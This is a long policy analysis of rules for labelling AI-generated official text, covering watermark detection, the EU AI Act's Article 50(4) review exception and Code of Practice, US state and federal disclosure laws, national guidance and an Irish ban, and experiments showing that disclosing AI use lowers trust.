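Text offers far fewer places to hide a pattern. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a method, cited by NTIA, in which a secret rule divides the possible next words into two lists at each step and the model favours one of them. A detector that knows the rule counts the favoured words and calculates whether there are too many to be a coincidence.

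Suppose the two lists are equally likely in human writing, so that about half of a person's words come from the favoured list, but 70% of the model's do. If a person has rewritten a fraction *e* of a text of *n* words, the expected count exceeds the human average by

0.4 × (1 − *e*) × √*n* standard deviations

An unedited 400-word statement scores 8, which almost never happens by chance. A 25-word sentence scores 2, as does a 100-word notice that an official has half rewritten. About 2 or 3% of human-written passages of those lengths would score at least 2 by chance, so an office that checked 1,000 of its own human-written notices would get about 20 or 30 false alarms.

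The Kirchenbauer watermarking method uses each word to set the lists of favoured and disfavoured words for the next, so changing one word also disrupts the test for the word after it. Official text contains many phrases that a model cannot vary, such as the name of a statute or a legal warning, which leaves less room for a watermark. Translating the text or having another model rephrase it can remove most of the watermark.

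European regulators have responded to these weaknesses by asking for several marks at once. The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to make their systems' output detectable as AI-generated. On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to do this (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Act's duties are mandatory and have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explained that providers whose systems were already on the market would get four more months if the EU adopted a separate amending law in time.

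Providers that sign the code commit to using both signed metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single technique is currently enough. Another law firm, Jones Day, puts the minimum at two layers of marking "where necessary" in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories must also offer users, authorities, researchers and the media tools for detecting the marks, usually free of charge. The code makes tools for recognising AI content after its marks have been removed optional, on the grounds that they are too immature. Under the Act, the organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to label certain texts for readers.

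A ministry could also sign its press releases so that anyone could check that they were genuine. This would expose forgeries, but it would not show whether a model had written the text or whether the text was accurate.

### Who can find out what

Suppose a benefits letter cites a rule that does not exist. The claimant sees only the letter, so a label on it is the only form of disclosure they would see without looking for it. If the label describes what the model did, such as drafting the explanation of the rules, it also gives the claimant a reason to look the rule up. The ministry's general statement might confirm that staff use Copilot, but that would not help the claimant with this letter.

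A journalist would want to know how many other letters contain the same mistake. If the labels use standard wording, the journalist can find out with a keyword search, as in Palm Beach. Without labels, the journalist could find the system's name in a register and request its logs, or try a detection tool on the letters. The tool would probably fail on short letters that staff had edited, and a negative result would not show that a person wrote them.

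To establish where a false sentence came from and who approved it, a judge would need the draft, the log and the signature. For a benefits letter, the draft may no longer exist. The Utah and California laws cover only law enforcement, so a Californian welfare office has no duty under SB 524 to keep what its chatbot wrote. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted in a press release on the California State Senate website, supported the bill because police narratives too often "become the default truth". The case for keeping drafts also applies outside policing, because a claimant who has to argue against an official letter is in a similar position.

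An auditor can learn whether people actually review the drafts, which no single case would reveal. If AI-drafted reports are labeled and the original drafts are kept, an auditor could compare 200 signed reports with their drafts and measure how much the officers changed. Where the software requires edits, a count of changed words would be misleading, so the auditor would also have to check whether officers corrected facts or only moved words around.

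## The European rule: label unless a person has reviewed the text and answers for it

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to deployers, meaning the companies, public bodies and professionals that use an AI system under their own authority. A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. It need not do so if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Another exception covers law enforcement. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026.

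The article does not define review or responsibility. The main guide to interpreting it is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July 2026 but put off formal adoption until every translation was ready. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted but gives no separate date. On 5 November the page offered them in every official EU language except Romanian.

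### Which texts the rule covers

The European Commission treats a text as published if a fairly large, open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. This excludes private letters, including professional ones, and texts on a company's internal network. To count as informing the public, a text must aim to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest are those that concern society at large, even if only locally, and merit debate or scrutiny. The guidelines' examples include politics, public administration and services, justice, security, health, the environment and consumer safety.

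Nearly everything a public body publishes meets these conditions. A council's notice about a library closure would count, because it tells local people about a public service. The rule covers less of what companies publish. It applies to a listed company's reports to investors, but not to advertisements and product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

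Because private letters are excluded, a claimant whose benefits letter cites a nonexistent rule has no right to a label under Article 50(4), even if no official read the letter before it went out. Other laws, such as data protection rules, may still help the claimant. The guidelines leave open whether mass letters are excluded too. If a tax office sends the same AI-written explanation to two million households, it reaches many unrelated readers, but each copy has a named recipient.

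The text must also come from an AI system. The Act's definition, like the Australian Taxation Office's, probably excludes rule-based programs such as WarnGen.

The duty to label falls on the deployer, which is the organisation and not the employees who use the AI tool under its instructions. A company that hires an advertising agency and leaves decisions about AI to the agency is not a deployer either. If the same reasoning applies when a ministry commissions a report from a consultancy, the duty would fall on the consultancy, even though the report commits the ministry. The rule also applies to organisations outside the EU that foresee their AI output being used inside it.

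### What counts as human review

The European Commission takes human review to mean that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of a text. At a minimum, they must check the facts. Editorial control is an alternative to review, and requires a responsible editor or similar body to actually use its power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance.

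Correcting spelling and grammar does not count as review. Neither does having an editorial policy, getting quick approval from someone who did not engage with the content, or using automated review. An office therefore can't meet the review requirement by having a second AI system check the first and then asking a person to correct the grammar.

Many ordinary sign-offs could fail this test. If an EU ministry cleared documents with an "ok" beside an officer's name, as the US State Department does, the mark would show who agreed but not whether that person had checked the figures. A lawyer might read a press release closely for legal risk without checking its rainfall statistics, so the ministry would still need someone who knew about rainfall to review them.

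Checking facts can take a lot of work. If errors occur independently at the 19% rate that *GovChat* found for legal citations, a draft with five citations has a 65% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.81⁵). If only one of the five is wrong, a reviewer who looks up one citation at random has a one in five chance of catching it. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer still has to look up every citation to know that all of them are correct.

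Review can be fast when the reviewer already knows the facts. A forecaster who has studied a storm for ten minutes can tell at a glance whether a draft warning names the wrong town. Forecasters in the Puerto Rico pilot could check a translated advisory within minutes because they had the English original beside it.

The exception covers only the version the reviewer saw. If a deployer uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after sign-off, the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated or manipulated, and the exception no longer applies. An EU weather service that published AI translations of approved warnings without anyone reading them, as the NWS does on its faster route, would have to label them.

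The guidelines are less clear about how small a later change can be and still count. They first refer to any AI modification after sign-off and then to any "substantive" intervention. Fixing a typo presumably does no harm, but shortening "Flooding may reach the old town" to "Flooding to reach old town" changes the forecast from possible to expected.

### Who answers for the text

The exemption from labelling requires both human review and editorial responsibility. The European Commission defines editorial responsibility as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing organisation can hold it. A minister who accepts full responsibility for an AI-written statement that nobody checked must therefore still label it.

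The public should be able to easily find the name and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or function, for instance in a website's legal information or in the publisher's details of a printed booklet. A reader who finds a mistake then knows whom to contact. The Commission cites accountability and trust as its reasons, and it takes the practice from the news media.

Official text can easily meet this condition. A ministry's name is already on what it publishes, and the ministry need not name the person who did the review, because an organisation or a function is enough. Readers who find a wrong flood level will know where to complain, but not who checked the figure.

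The EU's media law defines editorial responsibility as effective control over what a media service publishes, whether or not whoever has that control is legally liable. Under the guidelines, the AI Act's term should be read in line with media law but is still a separate concept. Editorial responsibility could fall to different parties under the two laws if, for example, a contractor chose everything on an agency's news site while the agency remained liable for it.

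### Police warnings without review or label

A deployer need not label a text if the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, published on social media without human review.

This exception is easier to defend for deepfakes than for text. A label on a fake video would ruin an undercover operation, but the police have no reason to hide how they wrote a public warning. People may also act on a warning within minutes, so an invented street name could send them the wrong way. The exception covers only uses that the law authorises for these purposes, which should exclude a police force's annual report or a press release about recruitment.

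### The Commission's cases

The table applies the whole test to examples that mostly come from the guidelines.

| Text | Informs the public on a matter of public interest? | Reviewed, with someone responsible? | Label required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic storm message on a weather institute's social media profile | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI-generated safety warning that an official approved | Yes | Yes, if the official examined the substance | No |
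| AI-altered investor report on a listed company's website, with no substantive review | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI-generated sustainability report that the company's compliance staff reviewed | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI translation of a person's article, checked by a person | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-written text on a staff intranet | No, because it is internal | Irrelevant | No |
| AI-written letter to one citizen | No, because it is private | Irrelevant | No |
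| Unreviewed police warning about terrorism, where the law authorises this use of AI | Yes | No | No |

The storm message and the safety warning could have identical wording, and a family reading either one would want to know whether it was accurate. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether the text needs a label depends on an official the family can't see. In its safety warning example, the Commission says only that the official "approved" the text. Elsewhere in the guidelines it says a cursory approval is not enough, so it must mean a careful one here.

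### What signatories to the Code promise

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary and also covers machine-readable marks. Six independent experts drafted it, and one of its two sections is for deployers. Signing it is one way to show compliance with Article 50(4), though not conclusive proof. Deployers that do not sign must show compliance by other means.

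Signatories agree to mark the texts that need it with an EU icon or an equivalent label. The icon consists mainly of the capital letters "AI", and some versions add "generated" or "modified". In user tests across several member states, people noticed all the designs, but those with an added word were significantly clearer and easier to notice. Organisations may use the icons free of charge, but using one does not by itself prove compliance, as the civil society project CADE points out in *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

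Readers must see the label without having to click on anything. It can go above or beside the headline, or in the publisher's details if these come at the beginning. If AI wrote only one part, such as a summary at the top of a human-written report, the institution may label just that part. Under the guidelines, a notice in the terms of use would not be enough, because few people read them.

The icons share the weakness of a yes-or-no label, since "AI modified" could mean that a model translated one paragraph or rewrote the conclusions. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values and algorithms, similarly say that generic "AI-generated" labels are often not informative enough. The Code encourages signatories to add a second layer that explains what AI changed, but does not require it. The drafters originally planned to distinguish AI-generated from AI-assisted content,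 but the European Commission dropped this distinction from the second draft in March 2026.

The Code's requirements for the review exception matter more for official text. News organisations that already follow editorial standards may rely on those standards. Other signatories must publish contact details and have a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and gives an overview of the staff and procedures for review. They do not have to document the review of any individual text.

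The first draft of the Code, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), also required the date of each review and approval and a reference to the approved version, such as a file name or web address. An inspector could have used these records to check whether the published text had changed after approval. The final Code makes further records about the review optional.

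The Code also seems to contain a drafting mistake in its definition of the texts it covers. Under the Act, a text is exempt from labelling only if it had review or editorial control and someone holds responsibility for it, so it needs a label if either condition is missing. The Code, however, covers only texts that had no review or control and for which nobody holds responsibility. Read literally, this leaves out an automatic storm message, because the weather institute is responsible for everything it publishes, and hardly any official text would need a label. The Act takes precedence, and the guidelines list the storm message as a text that needs a label, but an institution that read only the Code could get this wrong.

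### Who has signed, and what a breach costs

The Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that judgment the next day, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a client alert from the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. On 18 November, the European Commission's published list (2026) had 266 names, 219 of them in the section for deployers.

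This list is the clearest sign so far of how institutions are responding. The few public bodies among its deployers include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania, and the councils of Barcelona province and Harghita county in Romania. No national ministry or weather service has signed, and neither has the Commission. Many of the other deployers are advertising agencies, consultancies and news sites. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only the section for providers, although all three publish a lot of official text. An institution that has not signed may still be following the law, and one that believes it reviews everything has little reason to join.

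Deployers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for large companies with a turnover above €500 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so one with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. Signatories may get a smaller fine if they have kept their commitments under the Code.

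The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the rule against EU institutions and can fine them up to €750,000. Under the Act, each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. A town council could therefore be fined for an unlabelled notice in one country but not in another.

National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The duty covers texts published from 2 August 2026 onwards, even if a model wrote them earlier. Deployers did not get the four extra months to comply that providers of older AI systems received.

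### How much the exception leaves unlabelled

Nearly all official text passes through some kind of sign-off, so the exception could cover most of it. Suppose a ministry publishes 1,000 texts and a model drafts 300 of them. Competent staff check 240 of these drafts thoroughly, but a manager skims the other 60 and approves them. The ministry should label those 60. But the manager probably thinks of skimming as review, and the ministry's policy describes a proper procedure, so all 1,000 texts go out without a label and readers can't tell which 60 should have had one.

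The rule relies on institutions to judge whether they have checked a text properly, and a careless office is the least likely to judge itself correctly. The rule works better for systems designed to publish automatically, such as the weather institute's storm messages, because nobody can claim that a person read each text.

Outsiders have few ways to detect a false claim of review. An AI detector might suggest that a model wrote the text, but that would not be evidence of a breach, since a properly reviewed text can be entirely AI-written. Machine-readable marks have the same limitation, and editing can remove them. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), which examines the marking rule, gives the example of a journalist whose edits to an AI-generated fact-checking verdict destroy the record of its origin.

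The rule's supporters can reply that it encourages institutions to check a text and accept responsibility for it, since doing both lets them avoid a label. On this view, a label means that nobody has checked the text, and checking and accepting responsibility help the reader more than an icon would. A person who reads a flood warning needs the right river level, and a competent check makes that more likely whether a person or an AI wrote the warning.

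The official explanations of the rule do not fit this view very well. In the European Commission's press release on the Code, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they read. But the exception lets the ministry withhold that information about its 240 well-checked drafts. According to the Code's preamble, the label is meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review can make a text more trustworthy, but it does not change where the text came from. The exception therefore fits the purpose of warning people about unchecked text much better than the purpose of telling them about AI.

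The incentive to review text also depends on how readers react to the label. If they distrust labelled text, an office has a reason to check its drafts, but also a reason to exaggerate how well it checked them. If they ignore the label, the office has less reason to check, because under Article 50(4) it can publish text that nobody has read as long as the text is labelled.

Known failures suggest that sign-off often falls short of the Commission's definition of review. Bhattacharya collected government documents that reached the public with made-up citations, which reviewers would have found by looking up the references. Axon offers an option to plant absurd sentences in police reports, which would have little point if careful reading were the norm. These examples do not show how often reviewers are careless, because the public does not see the errors that careful reviewers catch.

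Measuring that would require records, and the final Code asks for very few. An authority that receives a complaint about an unlabelled report can ask the ministry for its review policy and the name of whoever is responsible, but it may find no record of who checked the report, when, or which version they saw. Morais Leitão advises its clients to keep an audit trail anyway, which is sensible for them, but a ministry that has only skimmed its drafts has less reason to keep one.

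Restoring the two records from the first draft would be a modest fix, since many offices already record approvals and a date and file name take seconds to add. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page presents the Code as adding no duties or administrative burden beyond the Act, which may be why the drafters did not keep the records. Even with both records, an inspector could not tell a quick "ok" from an hour of checking. The inspector would also need the model's original draft, as in California's rule for police reports, or the reviewer's notes on which facts they had looked up.

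## Rules for public bodies outside the EU Act: notices, guidance and bans

If a California state agency uses generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound) to write directly to someone about benefits, it must say so at the top of the letter. Article 50(4) of the EU Act does not give claimants in Europe this right. Elsewhere, public bodies work under a mixture of laws, staff guidance and bans. Lawmakers and officials disagree most over whether a human check should make a notice unnecessary, as it does in the EU.

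### California's notice on letters and chats

California Government Code section 11549.66 has applied since January 2025. It comes from SB 896, a law that the state enacted in September 2024, according to AGORA's *California SB 896 Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The section covers state agencies and departments that use generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services and benefits. Where the disclaimer goes depends on the medium:

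- In a letter, an email or another occasional message, it appears prominently at the start.
- In an online chat, it stays on display throughout.
- In an audio message or call, the agency gives it aloud at the start and again at the end.
- In a video, it stays on display throughout.

The agency must also explain how to contact a human employee, or link to a page that does. This may be more useful than the disclaimer to a claimant whose letter cites a nonexistent rule, because it gives them someone to ask. But the section does not require that the employee has seen the letter or can correct it.

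The EU rule leaves out private letters and California's leaves out press releases, so the two cover almost opposite sets of texts. Under section 11549.66, a Californian health department could therefore publish an AI-written measles warning without a notice, even if nobody had read it first.

The section has no exception for text that a person has reviewed. If it covers benefits letters, an AI-generated letter that a state caseworker spent an hour correcting needs the same notice as one that nobody read. By contrast, another 2024 California law, AB 3030, requires hospitals and clinics to put a similar disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

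It is unclear whether the section covers this. "Directly communicate" describes a chatbot better than a caseworker who drafts with a model, then edits and signs the result. But the section expressly mentions letters and emails, and it never defines the phrase. It also sets no penalty, so an agency that read it too narrowly would risk little under the section itself.

### AB 2412 and the problem of drafting help

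In February 2026 Tri Ta, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a bill to extend the notice to all communication with the public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2412* (2026), an analysis for legislators, lists social media posts, press releases, public health messages and general information among the texts that would need one. (Anyone looking up the existing law should know that this analysis sometimes misprints SB 896 as SB 986.)

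Ta argued that residents must know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI system, and that concealing AI use damages public confidence because government messages carry authority. Ta also wanted one rule for the whole state, since agencies would otherwise disclose inconsistently. The committee's analysis added that notices would help people find and fix AI errors quickly. A reader who knows that a model wrote a press release may well check a surprising figure, but only if notices aren't so frequent that readers start to ignore them.

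The analysis cites a 2024 survey in which 53% of the state employees who responded used generative AI at work. It interprets the bill as covering any public-facing material that "uses GenAI in the drafting". On that reading, a notice could appear on much of what the state publishes, including releases where a model had only suggested an opening sentence.

At first the bill met almost no resistance. In April Ta accepted an amendment clarifying that it covered both individual messages and general announcements. The Assembly passed it 73–0 on 4 May, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026). The Assembly's appropriations committee expected the costs to be minor because agencies could mostly comply by changing settings in existing systems. That is plausible for a chatbot, which can display the same notice in every conversation, but a press officer who pastes text from ChatGPT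 into a word processor has to remember to add the notice by hand.

A Senate committee approved the bill 12–1 on 9 June, but the next committee never heard it. Ta had the hearings of 12, 16 and 26 June cancelled. On 16 June, Ta also amended the bill so that "directly communicate" would now mean using generative AI "instead of a natural person", and would not include using it to help draft a communication.

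The April version would have required a press officer who drafted a measles warning with a chatbot to add a notice. The June version would have removed that requirement, even if nobody had reviewed the text, because a person was communicating and the AI was assisting. The new definition applied to the whole section, so the caseworker's letter, previously an unclear case, would not have needed a notice either. The bill began as an extension of the duty but could have ended up narrowing it for benefits letters.

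CalMatters lists no action on AB 2412 after the cancelled hearing of 26 June and gives no reason for the cancellations. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of the legislature's two-year session, which closed on 30 November, so the bill almost certainly died in committee, leaving Section 11549.66 unchanged.

### Two state laws and a federal bill

Montana's rule is much closer to the EU's. *Required disclosures by government entities* (2025) requires a disclosure when a government entity or state officer publishes AI-produced material that no "human in an appropriate responsible position" has reviewed. A public body must also disclose AI in any interface it offers to the public, such as a chatbot. The law has been in force since 1 October 2025, according to the law firm Orrick.

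Montana's test is based on the reviewer's job, while the test in the European Commission's guidelines is based on what the reviewer knows and does. If a weather office's head of communications approved an AI-written flood notice after correcting only two commas, the notice would need a label in the EU because nobody examined its substance. In Montana it might not, because a head of communications could well count as a responsible person and the section does not define review.

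Montana's police exception is narrower than the EU's. An officer investigating crimes may omit the disclosure only if it could endanger someone, let a suspect flee, damage evidence, intimidate witnesses or otherwise seriously harm the case. A notice on a public warning would rarely do any of those things.

Kentucky went furthest. Its *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, a statute in force since March 2025, requires state departments and agencies to publish a clear and conspicuous disclaimer when they use AI to make a decision about a citizen or business, to inform a decision, or to produce information that the public can access. This applies even if a person reviews the output. Read literally, the third case would cover a public web page whose text a chatbot had only tidied up.

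The duty covering AI that informs a decision appears to apply even to an official who asks a chatbot for policy advice and then writes the memo unaided. A breach would be hard to notice because the memo would contain no AI wording, and the section sets no penalty. But the statute requires a registry of AI systems and an annual report to the legislature, so legislators can at least see which tools agencies have.

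A federal proposal, the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act, has the most detailed sanctions. Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025. It would require every federal official, including the President, to put a plain-language disclaimer on content they created or altered with generative AI. The disclaimer would explain how they did so and with what technology, which comes close to disclosure by function. Agencies would publish yearly audits of their compliance. An official body that broke the rule would have to retract the content as far as possible and explain what went wrong. Employees could face discipline, and contractors could lose their contracts.

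However, the bill makes a large exception for text. It exempts a "routine textual draft" or other document that staff prepared with AI for efficiency, as long as agency staff reviewed it before publication. In *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025), Foster's office described the duty as covering AI images and video, and text that no human had reviewed. The bill does not define review or specify which staff must do it, so a junior employee's spelling check might be enough. The penalties would apply mostly to fake images, and rarely to press releases with invented statistics.

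### What guidance asks of staff

Most officials who draft with AI are following guidance, which is easier to change than a law and easier to ignore.

In the United Kingdom, the main document for press officers is Government Communications' *Generative AI policy*, last updated in August 2025. It lets staff use AI for first drafts, translations and plain-English summaries. Staff must tell people when they are dealing with an AI service instead of a human, and must get written consent before using AI to copy a person's likeness. They must declare other uses "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign".

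That is a strange test for disclosure because it makes the notice part of the publicity. A campaign about British technology might mention AI while a leaflet about pension changes would not, however much AI contributed to each, so a reader could learn nothing from the absence of a notice.

The policy instead requires human oversight whenever staff use generative AI to deliver communications to the public. For a press release, poster or mailed letter, this means involving both the person who creates the content and the lead for that activity. Suppliers must follow the policy too. If everyone complies, no unreviewed AI text reaches the public, and most of these texts would not need a label under the EU's rule either. But if a European office skips the review, it has a legal duty to label the text, while the British policy does not require a label in that case.

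In April 2025 Baroness Smith of Basildon, leader of the House of Lords, told Parliament that staff had AI tools to help draft answers to written parliamentary questions and that policy officials reviewed every response (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). Asked in January 2026 what proportion of answers involved AI, she replied the next month that the British government did not collect that data and had no specific policy on such answers beyond its general AI guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026).

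Without that figure, Parliament has to trust that the review was done well. Outside researchers have in some ways gone further than the government. Suvanto and colleagues estimated how many written statements to Parliament contained AI text.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, anyone who uses AI for a web page or social media post is responsible for telling the public about "any significant use". The notice should at least name the system and its version, and may add why the writer used it and how far they checked the output. For a newsletter summary, the guide suggests naming the tool, saying how much of the final text came from it, and listing the steps taken to make the text accurate. Staff who draft an email or a briefing note with AI must tell their managers. For chatbots and emails, the guide advises telling people when a message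 addressed to them is AI-generated.

A notice like the one for the newsletter would give a reader far more information than an "AI" icon. But the guide does not define "significant", so press officers might disagree about whether a model's first draft was still significant after heavy editing. The guide also advises staff not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". Staff presumably don't take this literally, since it would rule out using generative AI for nearly all official text.

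The Canadian guide is weakest on records. Officials must document activities "of business value", but the guide treats drafting, editing and translating with AI as daily tasks that will probably produce only temporary information. Officials may not need to document that information. If a food recall notice named the wrong product and a journalist asked whether a model introduced the error, the office could already have properly deleted the draft, even if the notice named the model and the manager remembered being told about it. The guide makes each institution responsible for monitoring its own compliance.

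Australia puts the duty on the agency as a whole, through the transparency statements described earlier. When a member of parliament asked about AI-assisted replies to residents, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, stressed that officers remain answerable for the replies they draft, even with AI's help.

These differences are typical. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed official guidelines from 14 countries in *Generative AI experimentation in government* (2026) and found them widespread but fragmented and uneven. As a result, according to the paper, some officials avoid the tools altogether while others use them inconsistently. Few governments systematically measure whether staff comply. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* similarly found that oversight bodies mostly issue guidance and do little enforcement. A rule requiring staff to disclose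 "significant" use may therefore be sensible, but most governments would not know how often staff follow it.

### Ireland's ban

A government can avoid the question of labels by keeping AI out of certain texts. In August 2026, Irish departments said civil servants were still forbidden to use AI to generate answers to members of parliament (TDs) or the media, Hosford reported. As an EU member, Ireland is also subject to Article 50(4), but the ban is stricter because it rules out even AI-written answers that someone has properly reviewed.

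The case for a ban is strongest for answers to parliamentary questions. TDs use these questions to find out what a department is doing, and the official who writes the answer has to find out first. If a model supplies a fluent answer, the official may check only whether it sounds right. A ban also gives readers a simpler assurance than any label could, because they don't have to wonder what "AI-assisted" means or how well someone reviewed the draft.

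Answering parliamentary questions without AI, as the rules require, takes a growing amount of staff time. Members of the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, had asked more than 41,000 questions by 9 June 2026, compared with 29,000 in the same period of 2025, according to Burne (2026), in *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked*. The headline attributes the surge to AI. If an answer takes two hours of staff time, an assumption made here only for scale, the extra 12,000 questions represent 24,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time from New Year to 9 June. AI makes questions quicker to write, but answers written without it take as long as before, so officials have a reason to use it despite the rules.

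Enforcing a ban would be hard. AI detectors are least reliable on short texts full of standard phrases, and many parliamentary answers are like this. Since civil servants may use certain AI tools for other work, someone also has to decide what counts as generating an answer. An official might ask a permitted tool to summarise a long file and then copy one sentence of the summary into the reply. In Canada, that official would have to tell a manager about the tool. Under a ban, telling a manager could mean admitting a breach, so the official has a strong reason not to, and the department would then lack the information it needs to catch an error.

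A ban therefore seems better suited to a narrow class of texts, those that are manageable in number and meant to reflect a person's own knowledge of the matter, than to everything a ministry writes. Even for parliamentary answers, a department would need spot checks, such as asking an official to produce the notes behind a reply.

### China, South Korea and private companies

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, mainly bind online services that generate or distribute content. They also require users who post AI-generated content on these services to declare it and use the service's labelling function. The measures contain no general exception for public bodies or for reviewed text, so on their wording a ministry that posts an AI-written notice on social media should declare it. They apply much less clearly to a printed letter.

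South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts its labelling duty on businesses that develop AI or supply AI products and services. A ministry that uses a chatbot to draft a press release appears to be only a user, with no duty to label the release. If the ministry offered the public its own chatbot, it might well count as a supplier.

Companies in the United Kingdom and the United States have no general duty like the EU's to label AI-written statements. Their duties depend on the sector, the contract or the harm. California's AB 3030, for example, covers clinics. According to the legal tracker ungovr (2026), Kentucky has no law requiring private websites to disclose bots, so misleading text there falls under general consumer-protection law. A listed company can be liable for a false statement in its reports whether AI or an employee wrote it.

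Contracts can cover more than these laws do. Firms that produce material for British government campaigns must follow the government's AI policy. The government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* also suggests that public buyers ask bidders whether they used AI to write their tenders. The note compares an AI tool to a hired bid writer, whose involvement a buyer might also want to know about, and does not treat its use as misconduct. A multinational has to follow Article 50(4) for its readers in the EU, so it may find it simplest to apply that rule everywhere.

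The table sets out the main rules and proposals for public bodies.

| Rule | Trigger | Form | Exception | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 11549.66 | A state agency uses AI to communicate directly with a person about services or benefits | Disclaimer, with a way to reach a human employee | None in the section | None in the section |
| AB 2412, June 2026 version (not enacted) | AI communicates with the public in place of a person | As above | AI that helps with drafting | None in the bill |
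| Montana | A public body publishes AI material that no responsible person has reviewed | Disclosure with the material | Some criminal investigations | None in the section |
| Kentucky | AI informs a decision or produces something the public can access | Clear disclaimer, with information about outside products | Trade secrets and security risks | None in the section |
| REAL Act (federal bill) | A federal official publishes content made or altered with AI | Disclaimer explaining the method and the technology | Routine text that staff have reviewed, among others | Retraction, discipline, loss of contracts |
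| Canadian guide | Significant use of AI in public content | Notice naming at least the system and version | Use that is not significant | None in the guide |
| UK communications policy | Declaring AI use supports a campaign's messages | No fixed form | Most drafting, with human oversight | None in the policy |
| Irish ban | AI generates an answer to a TD or the media | No notice, because the use is forbidden | Certain tools for other work | None announced |

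## What an AI label does to trust in a text and its author

Legislators who require AI notices expect readers to use them. The committee analysis of California's AB 2412, for example, predicted that notices would help people find errors. Since 2023, researchers have tested such expectations by showing people texts with and without a label. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the studies measured different things.

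Suppose a council publishes a notice that a library will close on 3 May. A resident may believe the date, agree with the decision, find the notice well written, and think highly of the officer who signed it. These are four separate outcomes: belief in the claims, persuasion, judged quality and trust in the author. A resident who learns that a chatbot drafted the notice might still believe the date but think less of the officer.

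### Trust in the person who discloses

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants judged people or organizations doing a piece of work, such as a professor grading, an applicant writing a cover letter, an analyst estimating a tax refund or a fund seeking investors. In every experiment, they trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not.

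*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the effect sizes. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading was 16% lower, investors' trust in firms was 18% lower when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers was 20% lower. If these are falls in the average rating, a 16% drop on a seven-point scale might be from 5 to 4.2, which is 13% of the distance between the ends of the scale. Other studies report effects as a percentage of that distance, so the two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse.

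Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler wordings. Trust still fell when participants read that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. That is discouraging for a ministry thinking of adding "a model drafted this and an officer checked it" to its reports, although some wordings may reduce trust less than others. Mandatory disclosure also lowered trust, so officials could lose trust because of a notice the law required.

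Disclosing AI use reduced trust even among participants who liked technology or thought AI accurate, though by less. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no detectable difference. In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann call this reaction a kind of hypocrisy, since people criticise others for something they do themselves.

In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. They suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. The loss of trust after an author admits using AI is the disclosure penalty, and the loss after someone else reveals it is the exposure penalty.

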